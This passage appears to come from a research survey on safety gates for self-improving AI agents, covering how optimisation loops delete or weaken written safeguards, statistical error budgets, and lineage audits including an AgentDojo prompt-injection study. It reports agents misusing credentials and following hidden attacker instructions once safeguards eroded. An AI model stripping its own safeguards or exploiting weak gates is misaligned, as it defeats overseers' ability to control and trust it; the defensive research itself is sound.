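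Two of the rules looked only at task success:

- The *greedy gate* accepts a child that solves more tasks in the batch than its parent.
- The *paired gate* uses a significance test. It considers only the tasks that one version solved and the other failed, and accepts the child if it won so many of these that chance would produce the result less than 5 per cent of the time.

With DeepSeek in AppWorld, the greedy gate left five of six loops unprotected, and four of these had no safeguards left. The paired gate left none of six unprotected. One greedy loop deleted the account check, the credential check and the general rule in turn, and the harness's measured harm rate was zero after each deletion. The gate then accepted the deletion of the owner label, which left nothing to stop the agent from misusing the credentials.

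### Accepting deletions by chance

In AppWorld, the safeguards hardly affected task success, so chance mostly decided whether the greedy gate accepted a deletion. The researchers call this *drift*, after the genetic drift that can spread a mutation with little effect on fitness. They approximate the two gates' acceptance probabilities as

$$P_{\text{greedy}}\approx\Phi(z),\qquad P_{\text{paired}}\approx\Phi(z-z_\alpha),\qquad z=\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

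Here $g$ is the true average gain in task success from the deletion, $n$ is the number of tasks in the batch, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on a single task. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent test. If a deletion has no effect on success, $z$ is zero, and the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of acceptance under the greedy gate and 5 per cent under the paired gate.

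The greedy gate rejects ties, so it would have accepted fewer neutral edits than this, about 36 per cent. It accepted 15 of 24 masked deletions. Noise therefore explains most of these acceptances, and a small gain in the batch explains the rest. That gain did not carry over to new tasks, where the final greedy harnesses solved 35.8 per cent and the original solved 40 per cent.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports a similar problem when models rewrote their own instructions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites were real improvements, so a gate that keeps every apparent gain will accept many harmful changes.

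The paired gate accepted only 2 of 42 masked deletions, but it also tended to reject small improvements. It accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy gate. It accepted an edit with a gain of 27.5 points 91 per cent of the time. Its protection is temporary because even rare mistakes accumulate over a long run.

### Accepting deletions because they help

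A significance test does not protect a safeguard that makes the agent worse at its tasks. In OpsSim, one safeguard tells the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting the entry. This confirmation rule alone is enough to protect DeepSeek, but asking takes a step. When the researchers limited the agent to three steps, it solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all its safeguards and 100 per cent with none.

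The researchers call this *selection*, because deleting the safeguard truly raises task success. The paired gate accepted only 9 of 292 deletions whose expected gain was too small for the test to detect reliably ($z$ below 1.645), but 46 of 92 whose expected gain was larger. For DeepSeek and two other models that needed the confirmation rule, it accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete that rule from the full harness.

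Selection can also weaken the wording of a safeguard without deleting it. In 18 further AppWorld loops, a model was told to make the harness cheaper to run and could rewrite it freely. Ten of its accepted edits changed safety text, and seven of those relaxed a check. One proposed rewrite told the agent to check the account only if a note's owner was uncertain or seemed to be someone else. With no other safeguards present, the agent caused harm in 63 per cent of trap tasks under this version, compared with 38 per cent under the original, because it now checked only when it was already suspicious.

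### How a larger batch can make matters worse

A larger batch measures task success more precisely, which usually makes a gate more reliable. But the gate can also more easily detect the gain from removing a safeguard that lowers task success. In the formula, $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, so a gate with four times as many tasks can detect a gain half as large.

Suppose a deletion lets the agent solve another 15 per cent of tasks and never makes it fail one it used to solve. The paired gate then accepts the child only if it has at least five wins, because the probability of five wins and no losses by chance is $1/32$, while for four wins it is $1/16$. A batch of 20 tasks contains at least five wins only 17 per cent of the time, and a batch of 40 does 74 per cent of the time.

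So and colleagues produced this situation by giving the agent four steps, enough for all the safeguards, and making the owner fail to reply on some tasks. As a result, only the confirmation rule reduced task success. When it lowered success by 15 percentage points, paired gates with 20-task batches kept all six harnesses protected, but with 40-task batches all six became unprotected.

The researchers' simulator had predicted about two losses in the smaller-batch group, so seeing none was slightly lucky. The loops also lasted only eight generations. If a 20-task gate accepts the deletion 17 per cent of the time, the safeguard would probably be lost in a longer run, so the smaller batch mainly delays the loss.

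When the safeguard lowered scores by only 3 percentage points, five of six loops with 120-task batches became unprotected, while none with 40-task batches did. This result is less certain because the 120-task batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. If the gate had counted each task only once, it would have rejected 4 of the 10 deletions it accepted across the two score reductions tested.

More trap tasks help a gate that also checks for harm, so the remedy is not simply to use small batches. One such gate, which rejected any new harm in its batch, was tested in a version of OpsSim where each safeguard prevented a different harm. Protection was lost in five of six loops when trap tasks made up 10 per cent of the batch, and in one of six when they made up half. But when safeguards overlapped, the same gate accepted all 17 masked deletions proposed to it, even when trap tasks made up half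 the batch.

### When a harness moves to a weaker model

A harness that has lost its backups may remain safe as long as the same model runs it. But developers often change the model, and they may not repeat the safety tests. The DGM experiments show why reusing an evolved harness is attractive. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, while the founder solved 19 per cent on the same model.

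In one AppWorld loop, the gate checked every trap task in its batch for new harm. It detected none and accepted the deletion of the account check, the owner label and the general rule, which left only the credential check. The final harness caused harm in 2.5 per cent of trap tasks under DeepSeek and 57.5 per cent under the weaker Qwen3-30B. The original harness caused none under either model.

The next table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops for each. Two are the greedy and paired gates. Another two reject children that show new harm, one using the batch and the other using a separate audit of 120 runs. The fifth, the removal test, accepts a child only if it stays protected when any one of its remaining safeguards is removed. The two harm gates and the removal test also require the child to beat its parent on task success.

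| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Average final margin | Harm under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Rejects new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Rejects new harm in a 120-run audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Removal test | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Under the 120-run audit, every harness stayed safe for DeepSeek, but five of the six ended with a margin of only 1. Results differed between the models because they did not follow the same safeguards. The owner label and the credential check were interchangeable for DeepSeek, while Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner label. Under Qwen3-30B, final harnesses that kept the owner label and at least one other safeguard caused harm in 2 of 200 runs. Those with only the owner label caused harm in 9 of 40 runs, and those without it in 89 of 200.

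Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so it might have misused credentials simply because it was failing. But the researchers found that it often ran out of steps under every harness, including the original, which caused no harm, so the missing safeguards are a better explanation. The problem was also largely confined to weak models. With the stronger GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Sol in harnesses that remained protected under DeepSeek, harm rates were only 2.5 percentage points higher for the other gates than for the paired gate.

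Margin is therefore an imperfect guide to safety under another model, because it counts safeguards by how well they work for one model, and another model may follow different ones.

### GEPA kept the rules and changed the behaviour

Deleting safeguards on purpose shows how a gate responds, but an optimiser might never propose such deletions. The researchers therefore also ran an unmodified copy of GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, three times in AppWorld. GEPA maintains a pool of candidate prompts and adds a child if it beats its parent on four tasks. The score in these runs measured only task success.

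All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word and caused no harm under DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had rewritten the notes template to include an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. Under Qwen3-30B, one of these two caused harm in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, compared with 0 of 80 for the original.

These numbers are small, and the harm occurred on only two and three of the 20 tasks. They are useful mainly as an example of a change that counting safeguards would miss. All four safeguards were still present, and under DeepSeek they overrode the new instruction. A model used to label weakened safeguards also classified all four as intact.

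### Freezing safety text and testing removals

One remedy is to stop the search from editing safety text. In four of the AppWorld loops with free rewriting, software restored the original safety text after every edit. The final harnesses caused no harm under DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9 per cent of runs under Qwen3-30B. They also solved 72.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, more than the harnesses from any other gate tried with free rewriting. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the confirmation rule protected all six loops and lowered task success by about 5 percentage points compared with the greedy gate.

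Freezing text requires the developer to know which text matters for safety, and it cannot stop an agent from adding contrary instructions elsewhere. Outside its frozen text, one of the four AppWorld harnesses gained a tip that discouraged extra account checks.

The other remedy is the removal test from the table above, a form of *ablation testing*. It works because a protected child that stays protected whichever single safeguard is removed has a margin of at least 2. Suppose an edit deletes the account check from the original AppWorld harness. Removing any one of the three remaining safeguards still leaves harm below 5 per cent, so the gate can accept the edit. If the edit deletes the credential check instead, also removing the owner label raises harm to 5.8 per cent, so the gate should reject it.

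The test ran 30 trap tasks for each removed safeguard, or about 1,200 runs over the six loops. This is still a small sample. If a removal raised harm to 10 per cent, the harness would still pass it about 18 per cent of the time. Of the gate's 22 decisions, 4 were wrong acceptances, which is why several loops ended with a margin of 1.

The loss in performance depended on how much the safeguards interfered with the work. In AppWorld, the removal test did not reduce task success compared with the greedy gate. In three-step OpsSim, it kept every loop protected, but its final harnesses had a task success rate 35 percentage points lower because it preserved three safeguards that used steps. The removal test checks only whether each safeguard is needed, and in all three loops with free rewriting it let the wording of the credential check weaken.

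### How far these results extend

Both environments had one type of harm and four written safeguards, and in most loops the researchers planted the deletions. The experiments therefore do not show how often real optimisers would lose safeguards. The researchers recorded their predictions before most of the tests, and 113 of 177 held. Seven of the 14 predictions behind their main claims held, and the misses did not reverse any of those claims.

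Some safeguards also have little effect because the model already does what they require. In a separate customer-service benchmark, the researchers deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a record. DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. A search could delete such a rule without any immediate effect, and the loss would matter only if a later model did not ask without being told to.

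The main experiments also used chains, in which an accepted child replaces its parent. GEPA's pool is closer to an archive, but a child must still beat its parent to enter. An archive such as the DGM's keeps any child that can still edit code, so the effects of storing worse versions have to be inferred.

An archive would preserve the original harness, so losing a safeguard in one lineage would not remove it from the whole population. But the archive would also store harnesses with deletions that a gate on task success usually rejects. If deleting a safeguard slightly reduces task success, so that $z$ is −1, the greedy gate has about a 16 per cent chance of accepting the deletion. The DGM would store any child with this deletion if it still worked, and the child's higher-scoring descendants could also lack the safeguard.

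The DGM's selection formula also favours versions with few children. If a change deletes a backup without affecting the score, the new child has twice the selection weight of its parent, provided the parent has no other children. Every new version gets this advantage, but as a result the search does not automatically return to the version with more safeguards. When a safeguard reduces task success, an operator who deploys the highest scorer is also more likely to choose a version without it.

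Requiring every stored child to pass the paired gate would prevent much of the drift, but it would also exclude the lower-scoring versions that an archive exists to keep. One option is to apply the strict test only to edits that weaken a safeguard. In six AppWorld loops, So and colleagues tried such a gate, and it kept all four safeguards in each loop. This approach depends on correctly identifying those edits, which would have been difficult in the GEPA runs.

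An archive could also use the removal test without requiring a higher score, which would let it keep weak versions whose safeguards still overlap. But incompetence could distort this test too. An agent that cannot log in will cause no harm whichever safeguard a tester removes, so its margin will look larger than it is until somebody repairs the agent.

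## How do mistakes add up over many checks?

A gate that relies on tests will sometimes be wrong, and an archive-based search may use it dozens of times in one run. A *false acceptance* occurs when the gate passes an unsafe child, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects a safe one.

Suppose a gate wrongly passes an unsafe child 1 per cent of the time, and a run proposes 80 unsafe children. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

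$$1-(1-0.01)^{80}\approx 0.55$$

Only unsafe proposals count towards this figure. If 8 of the 80 children are unsafe, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. A developer can therefore tell little about a run's total risk from a gate's error rate without knowing roughly how often the search proposes something unsafe.

Errors are often not independent. If all 80 children share a fault that the test cannot detect, the gate passes all of them. The expected number of false acceptances is the sum of the error rates, here 0.8, whether or not the errors are independent. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) calls this sum the total risk budget.

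False rejections accumulate too. If a gate wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe children, a particular series of 20 safe edits has only a 12 per cent chance of passing every check. An archive reduces this loss because the search can return to the same parent and try again, but that won't help if the gate always rejects the same kind of safe change.

### Counting along a lineage and across an archive

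Suppose one proposal in ten contains an unsafe change, and the gate passes all the safe proposals and 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. Across 80 proposals, the chance that at least one unsafe change enters the archive is about 8 per cent. The chance that a single lineage of ten accepted changes contains at least one unsafe change is about 1 per cent.

The lineage figure applies to a claim that a particular endpoint has inherited no unsafe change, and the archive figure applies to a claim that no unsafe version has become available as a parent.

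But the lineage figure assumes that nobody chose the lineage for its results. An operator usually picks the endpoint after seeing all the scores, and removing a safeguard can raise a score. If unsafe versions always outscore safe ones, one false acceptance anywhere in the archive makes the chosen endpoint unsafe, and the risk is 8 per cent. A developer who wants to vouch in advance for whichever version wins should therefore count every check in the archive.

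These figures are for a gate that examines each change once. If the gate tests the whole child every time, it has another chance to catch an inherited fault in each generation. If each test independently misses a fault 1 per cent of the time, all three tests in a row would miss it about once in a million times. The fault could still pass every test if they share a blind spot.

### What 60 clean runs can show

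A child may complete 60 test runs without a violation and still be unsafe. If its true violation rate is $p$, the probability of 60 clean runs is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 0.049$$

so the test rules out rates above about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, and nothing lower. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs, and below 0.1 per cent about 3,000. The runs also have to resemble the situations the agent will meet in use.

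### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

A search tests many versions and keeps the ones that score highest, so their scores tend to overstate how good they are. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. For example, if 16 equally good versions each attempt 60 tasks and each score has a standard error of 6 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

Hu and Tang model how much of a winner's lead is real. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and $e$ the standard deviation of the noise in each candidate's own score. The share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is then

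$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If true effects vary by 2 points and the noise is 6 points, 10 per cent of a measured lead is real on average, so a lead of 10 points reflects a real advantage of about 1 point. When Hu and Tang chose winners on 16 test questions, between 1 and 51 per cent of the measured lead was real.

Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. If a change lowers the true score by one standard error, a gate that accepts any apparent gain will still pass it about 16 per cent of the time, and the log will then record a harmful change as an improvement.

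Hu and Tang then ran complete self-improvement loops under a plan they had fixed in advance. When a loop reused 16 questions to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 unseen ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Auditing the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gains, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

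The same problem affects safety scores. An agent with a true violation rate of 5 per cent has about a 4.6 per cent chance of completing 60 runs without a violation. Among 80 such agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 per cent. An operator who searches the archive for a clean record is likely to find one even if every version is equally unsafe. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on new cases.

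### Spreading an error budget over many changes

A developer can decide in advance how much risk of a false acceptance to allow over a whole run, and divide it among the checks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply this idea to self-improvement, replacing Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. If $\alpha_k$ is the permitted error at check $k$ and $\delta$ is the total budget, the rule is

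$$\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\cdots\le\delta$$

The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances of the individual errors. The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is therefore at most $\delta$, even if the errors are related.

Wu and colleagues also simulated what happens without such a budget. The system adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, and a simple gate compared each child with its parent on eight tasks. In 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs, the gate accepted at least one change that brought no improvement.

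Their budget concerns performance, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a child whose violation rate is 5 per cent or more, across 80 checks. The table shows how many runs each child must complete without a violation, depending on how the developer divides the budget.

| Permitted error at check $k$ | Clean runs at 1st check | At 10th check | At 80th check |
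|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time, with no overall budget | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Equal shares, $0.05/80$ | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ | 72 | 151 | 230 |
| $0.05/(kH_{80})$, where $H_{80}=1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1{80}$ | 90 | 135 | 176 |

Without a budget, a run that proposed 80 children at the 5 per cent limit would accept at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. Equal shares reduce this to at most 5 per cent and need only 2.4 times as many test runs, because each additional clean test run multiplies the evidence. Equal shares and the last rule require the developer to know the number of checks in advance. The rule in the third row works for a run of any length, but the test gets stricter with each child.

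The main drawback is false rejection. A child with a true violation rate of 1 per cent, well within the limit, passes the 59-run test about 55 per cent of the time, the 144-run test 24 per cent of the time, and the 230-run test 10 per cent of the time.

This conflict is more severe in very long searches. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires an endless search to keep the sum of its false acceptance rates finite and never stop accepting useful changes. A constant error rate of 1 per cent breaks the first condition, and a gate that becomes stricter too quickly may break the second. The paper reports its strongest impossibility result for schedules in which the permitted error falls as a power of the number of checks, as in the third row of the table.

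Wu and colleagues wrote their protocol for a system that replaces one version with the next. The addition rule does not need the checks to form a chain, so by inference it also covers a branching archive, provided that every check in every branch draws on the same budget. If ten branches each had their own 5 per cent budget, the limit for the whole archive would be 50 per cent. Failed and interrupted checks also use up budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The record of how much budget has been used has to be protected from the agent as strongly as the gate itself.

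### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

A tester can save money by looking at the results as they arrive and stopping early. This raises the error rate of an ordinary significance test, because each look gives a lucky streak another chance to cross the threshold. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate however often the tester looks.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) builds such a test from a betting game. As in the paired gate described earlier, only tasks that one version solves and the other fails count. Wealth starts at 1, grows by 50% each time only the child succeeds, and falls by 50% each time only the parent does. If the child is no better than the parent, the game is at best fair, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The gate therefore accepts the child when wealth reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss.

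The same method could test safety directly, by checking whether a violation rate is below 5 per cent. The tester would multiply the wealth by $1/0.95$ after each clean run and set it to zero after a violation. The wealth reaches 20 after 59 clean runs, which matches the first row of the table. A more cautious bet multiplies the wealth by about 1.026 after a clean run and halves it after a violation. A child with no violations then needs 116 clean runs to pass, and a child with one violation can still pass after 143. The tester has to choose the bet before seeing the results.

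### What each method guarantees

PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate, but ZayxShawn states that this guarantee does not extend to the whole run. If a run tests 80 useless candidates at the 5 per cent level, the limit still allows four false acceptances on average.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a limit on how much existing ability a change may destroy. SAGE counts the tasks that only the child solves as wins and those that only the parent solves as losses. It accepts the child if three conditions hold:

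- the wins outnumber the losses, even after the gate gives losses extra weight;
- the wins are too numerous for chance to explain easily;
- the child fails no more than a set share of the tasks that its parent solved.

With equal weights, eight wins and no losses are enough, but five wins and three losses are not. Wang and colleagues also note that SAGE reuses its validation tasks, so it does not control errors over a series of changes.

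Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a larger system, SEA, that combines anytime-valid tests with a budget for the whole run. Check $k$ receives

$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the total budget and the constant makes the shares add up to it. In the safety example above, this rule would require 68 clean runs at the first check, 162 at the tenth and 226 at the eightieth. SEA's gate estimates a lower bound on the child's gain, subtracts a correction for the way the edit changes the agent's own data, and keeps the parent when the evidence is too weak.

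Sengupta takes the individual tests from published theory but leaves open whether their guarantees still hold when an agent generates the data that the gate uses to evaluate that agent. In the experiments on real coding tasks, Sengupta left out the gate for harness edits to save time, so they do not help answer this question.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. This guarantee is weaker, but it leads to fewer false rejections. Each acceptance allows later tests to be more lenient. On average over three benchmarks and two models, 2.78 per cent of the changes TRUST accepted made the agent worse, compared with 45.59 per cent for a greedy gate.

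| Method | What it limits | Scope | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting a change that does not raise accuracy | One candidate | Somebody fixes the candidate before testing it on fresh tasks |
| SAGE | The same chance, and the observed share of solved tasks that the child now fails | One comparison | As for PACE, with pass-or-fail scores |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of accepting any change that is not an improvement | Whole run | Each test remains valid given everything that happened before it |
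| SEA | The same, as an aim | Whole run | The guarantees survive when the agent shapes its own data, which nobody has proved |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted changes that lose more than a set tolerance | Whole run | Reusing tasks biases the results by no more than an assumed amount |

All five concern improvement on a chosen score, so they cover safety only if that score measures it. A significance test will pass even a change that raises the score by removing a safeguard. TRUST's guarantee would be weak for safety, since 5 per cent of 40 accepted changes is two unsafe versions, and either could become a parent. Its tolerance also allows small losses, which can accumulate.

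The assumption of fresh tasks is hard to meet. Many loops reuse one set of tasks, and some propose several candidates and test only the best. Hu and Tang point out that either practice invalidates the guarantees of PACE and of the standard significance test that SAGE builds on.

Like the paired gate, these methods would keep most lower-scoring versions out of an archive. To avoid this, an operator could apply the error budget to a safety test when the archive stores a version, and test for improvement only when choosing a version to use.

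Some checks have no sampling error to add up. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent runtime in which no action can take effect without a single-use permission token. A program checks this rule in all 291 reachable states of a simplified model of the runtime, and the developer repeats the check at every release. To show that the checker can fail, Soni also runs it on deliberately broken models, which it must reject. Because the check is exhaustive, repeating it creates no new chance of a lucky pass. But the result holds only for the model, so if the model leaves out a way around the token, every release will pass with the same flaw.

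### Do better checks at each step help?

The evidence that stricter gates stop bad changes is fairly consistent. In one of ZayxShawn's experiments, one real improvement was available among many useless edits. Between 30 and 42 per cent of the changes that a greedy gate accepted were not improvements, while PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no large improvement was available, the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The experiments used small models with editable prompts, and each result comes from only three to five runs.

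It is less clear that stricter gates lead to better agents. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged 8.7 points more than the same system with a naive gate. But in Hu and Tang's planned study, neither of the two new rules beat greedy acceptance over complete runs, and on one benchmark a standard significance test missed 7 to 12 points of the available gain. The systems and tasks differed, so these results do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that a strict gate helps most when harmful proposals are common and useful ones have effects large enough to detect.

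*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on safety. It starts from the problem that two updates can look identical to an existing gate but differ in safety. In one of its small simulated worlds, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates earned the same reward in the same number of moves, but two of them displaced the sushi. A gate that checks only the reward and the number of moves cannot distinguish those two from the others, whatever its threshold.

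DoppelVet handles each proposed update in four steps:

1. It searches for an alternative update that gives the existing gate exactly the same evidence but leads to visibly different behaviour.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. A language model compares the two records and judges whether the proposed update is riskier. It does this twice, with the order reversed, because the order can affect its judgement.
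4. The system accepts the update, rejects it or abstains. It also abstains if it finds no suitable alternative, and an abstention leaves the agent unchanged.

Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten generations of updates. They counted a run as degraded if any accepted version fell below its starting program on a hidden score that included side effects.

| Gate | Runs with a harmful update | Runs with any degradation | Runs degraded at the end |
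|---|---|---|---|
| Existing gate | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Four critics that see only the proposed update | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.00% |

DoppelVet also accepted 89.58 per cent of the safe updates it could have accepted, so it did not achieve this by rejecting nearly everything. Only two of the 464 runs degraded at any point. But if harmful updates continued to appear at the same rate, about 7 per cent of runs would contain one after 80 generations.

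The programs in this experiment were simple enough for the researchers to try every possible update. Results were weaker for agents that handled customer-service conversations, where the search for an alternative is only approximate. Agents using the memories that DoppelVet selected broke a rule in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 of 176 under the existing gate. DoppelVet also only compares the proposed update with the alternative, so if both are unsafe, it may accept the less harmful one. Duan and colleagues state that a favourable comparison does not certify an update as safe.

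In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss from missed improvements. Their agents learned to trade in simulated markets by rewriting a document of skills. At each step the agent proposed several new versions of the document, and the researchers later tested every version, including those the gate had rejected, on unseen tasks. They compared an open acceptance rule with one that required an improvement and guarded against regressions.

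| Measure | Open rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved results on unseen tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the gate's tests and the unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

"Harmful" here means a loss of trading performance, so these figures do not measure safety violations. The safeguards halved the harmful updates, but the gate's tests predicted results on unseen tasks no better than before. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates. Agents with safeguards still did better on average on all five measures of learning, retention and adaptation, so in this setting the benefit of avoiding harmful updates outweighed the loss from missed improvements.

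The balance could be different in an archive. A false rejection also loses any improvements that would have appeared among the rejected version's descendants, and a false acceptance can pass a fault to all the descendants of the accepted version.

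## What can checking a whole lineage reveal?

A faulty change that passes a gate usually stays in the code of later versions, so a developer can still find it by examining the lineage. A lineage check can examine a version's history back to its founder, using saved code, logs and test results. It can also estimate what may go wrong among the version's future descendants.

### Comparing a version with its founder

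In the earlier example of a refusal rate that falls from 99 to 89 per cent over 20 steps, each child is half a percentage point worse than its parent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 99 to 98.5 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a developer would need to test each version about 6,100 times. Detecting the total drop from 99 to 89 per cent would take only about 70 tests each of the founder and the endpoint.

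The comparison is only fair if both versions face the same test. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend measuring successive versions with one fixed evaluator in one fixed environment. If $r(a)$ is the risk measured in this way for version $a$, the changes at each step add up to the total change:

$$r(a_n)-r(a_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(a_i)-r(a_{i-1})\right]$$

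If the evaluator changes partway along the lineage, the sum mixes changes in the agent with changes in the test. A stricter judge, for example, would raise the measured risk of an unchanged agent. Gong and colleagues suggest scoring saved versions with both the old and the new evaluator to separate the two effects. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes the same comparison and adds a protected reference test as a third measurement.

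A developer can also read the total difference between the founder's code and the endpoint's. This is often shorter than the full series of changes because it leaves out edits that were later reversed. It also shows the combined effect of losses that look minor separately. In the AppWorld loop that lost its safeguards one at a time, each child lacked only one rule that its parent had, but a comparison with the founder would have shown three of the four rules missing before the last one was lost.

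### Repeating old safety tests

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called Boundary Drift, which compares an agent's decisions on a fixed set of safety tests before and after it has changed. If $\mathbf{b}(a)$ is the list of decisions that version $a$ makes on these tests, the drift of version $a_t$ is

$$BD_t=d\big(\mathbf{b}(a_0),\,\mathbf{b}(a_t)\big)$$

where $d$ is a way of measuring the difference that the developer chooses in advance.

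Suppose the founder correctly refuses 50 harmful test requests and carries out 50 harmless ones. A later version carries out five of the harmful requests and refuses five of the harmless ones. Its refusal rate is still 50 per cent, but 10 of its 100 decisions have changed, so its drift is 0.10 if $d$ is the share of decisions that differ. In another lineage, a version that corrected ten of its founder's mistakes on the same tests would also have a drift of 0.10, so the developer has to check the changed decisions against the right answers too. Chen and colleagues offer the measure as a proposal, not an established method.

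An agent can make different decisions on the same task even when nothing about it has changed. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, ran an unmodified banking agent three times on the same tasks with the model's temperature set to zero. Its success or failure still differed in 10 of 135 paired comparisons. A developer should therefore first measure how much the founder's results vary across repeated runs.

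Old tests are also worth repeating after unrelated changes. Lin and colleagues tested trading agents on the same hidden task after their second and fifth updates, with the three updates in between devoted to other skills. Agents using SkillOpt, a method that edits a document of skills, did worse on the later test in 20.8 per cent of cases, compared with 23.6 per cent for agents that did not learn. But when their performance fell, it fell further, by an average of 5.6 points on the benchmark's scale compared with 3.1. These were losses of trading performance, but safety losses could be just as uneven, and an average over many lineages would then hide the few that had become much less safe.

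A fixed set of tests also goes out of date as agents develop new kinds of failure. A developer who adds tests can still compare later agents with the founder by running the new tests on saved older versions too.

### An audit in a simulated bank

Li and Zhu compared each agent with its own starting point on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that the experiments on combined updates also used. The agents ran on the frozen model Qwen 3.7 Flash. Before running any model, they checked the programs that score the tasks and found 4 of 16 faulty, including one that accepted every answer. They dropped the task which that program scored and repaired the other three programs, which left 15 families of tasks.

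They then ran the whole process three times, from collecting experience to the final tests, and called each repetition a lineage. In each lineage, the starting agent attempted 22 ordinary tasks, and three methods learned from the same record of those attempts. The methods were SkillOpt; ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from successes and failures; and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures that worked. The researchers froze what each method had learned before opening the final tests. Across the three lineages, the final tests consisted of 135 ordinary tasks and about 400 episodes in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the bank's data.

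| Measure | Starting agent | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Attacks that the agent read | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Attacked episodes with an unauthorised change to the account | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

SkillOpt made the agent better at its job but also more exposed to attack. It wrote skills that instruct the agent to inspect past transactions and files before acting, and that data often contained the attacker's instructions. The share of attacks the agent carried out after reading them fell slightly, from 60.5 per cent before SkillOpt to 56.2 per cent after. A gate that tested only how the agent responds to attacks it is shown would therefore have recorded an improvement.

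The overall gain in ordinary tasks also hid some losses. With SkillOpt, the agent solved 23 tasks that the starting agent had failed, but failed 10 that the starting agent had solved. Some of these differences will be noise.

The three lineages did not all change in the same way. The next table shows the change from the starting agent under SkillOpt, in percentage points.

| Measure | Lineage 1 | Lineage 2 | Lineage 3 |
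|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved | +11.1 | +15.6 | +2.2 |
| Attacks that the agent read | +4.4 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Attacked episodes with an unauthorised change | +0.7 | +12.2 | +17.8 |
| Attacks that succeeded | −7.4 | +7.3 | +10.4 |

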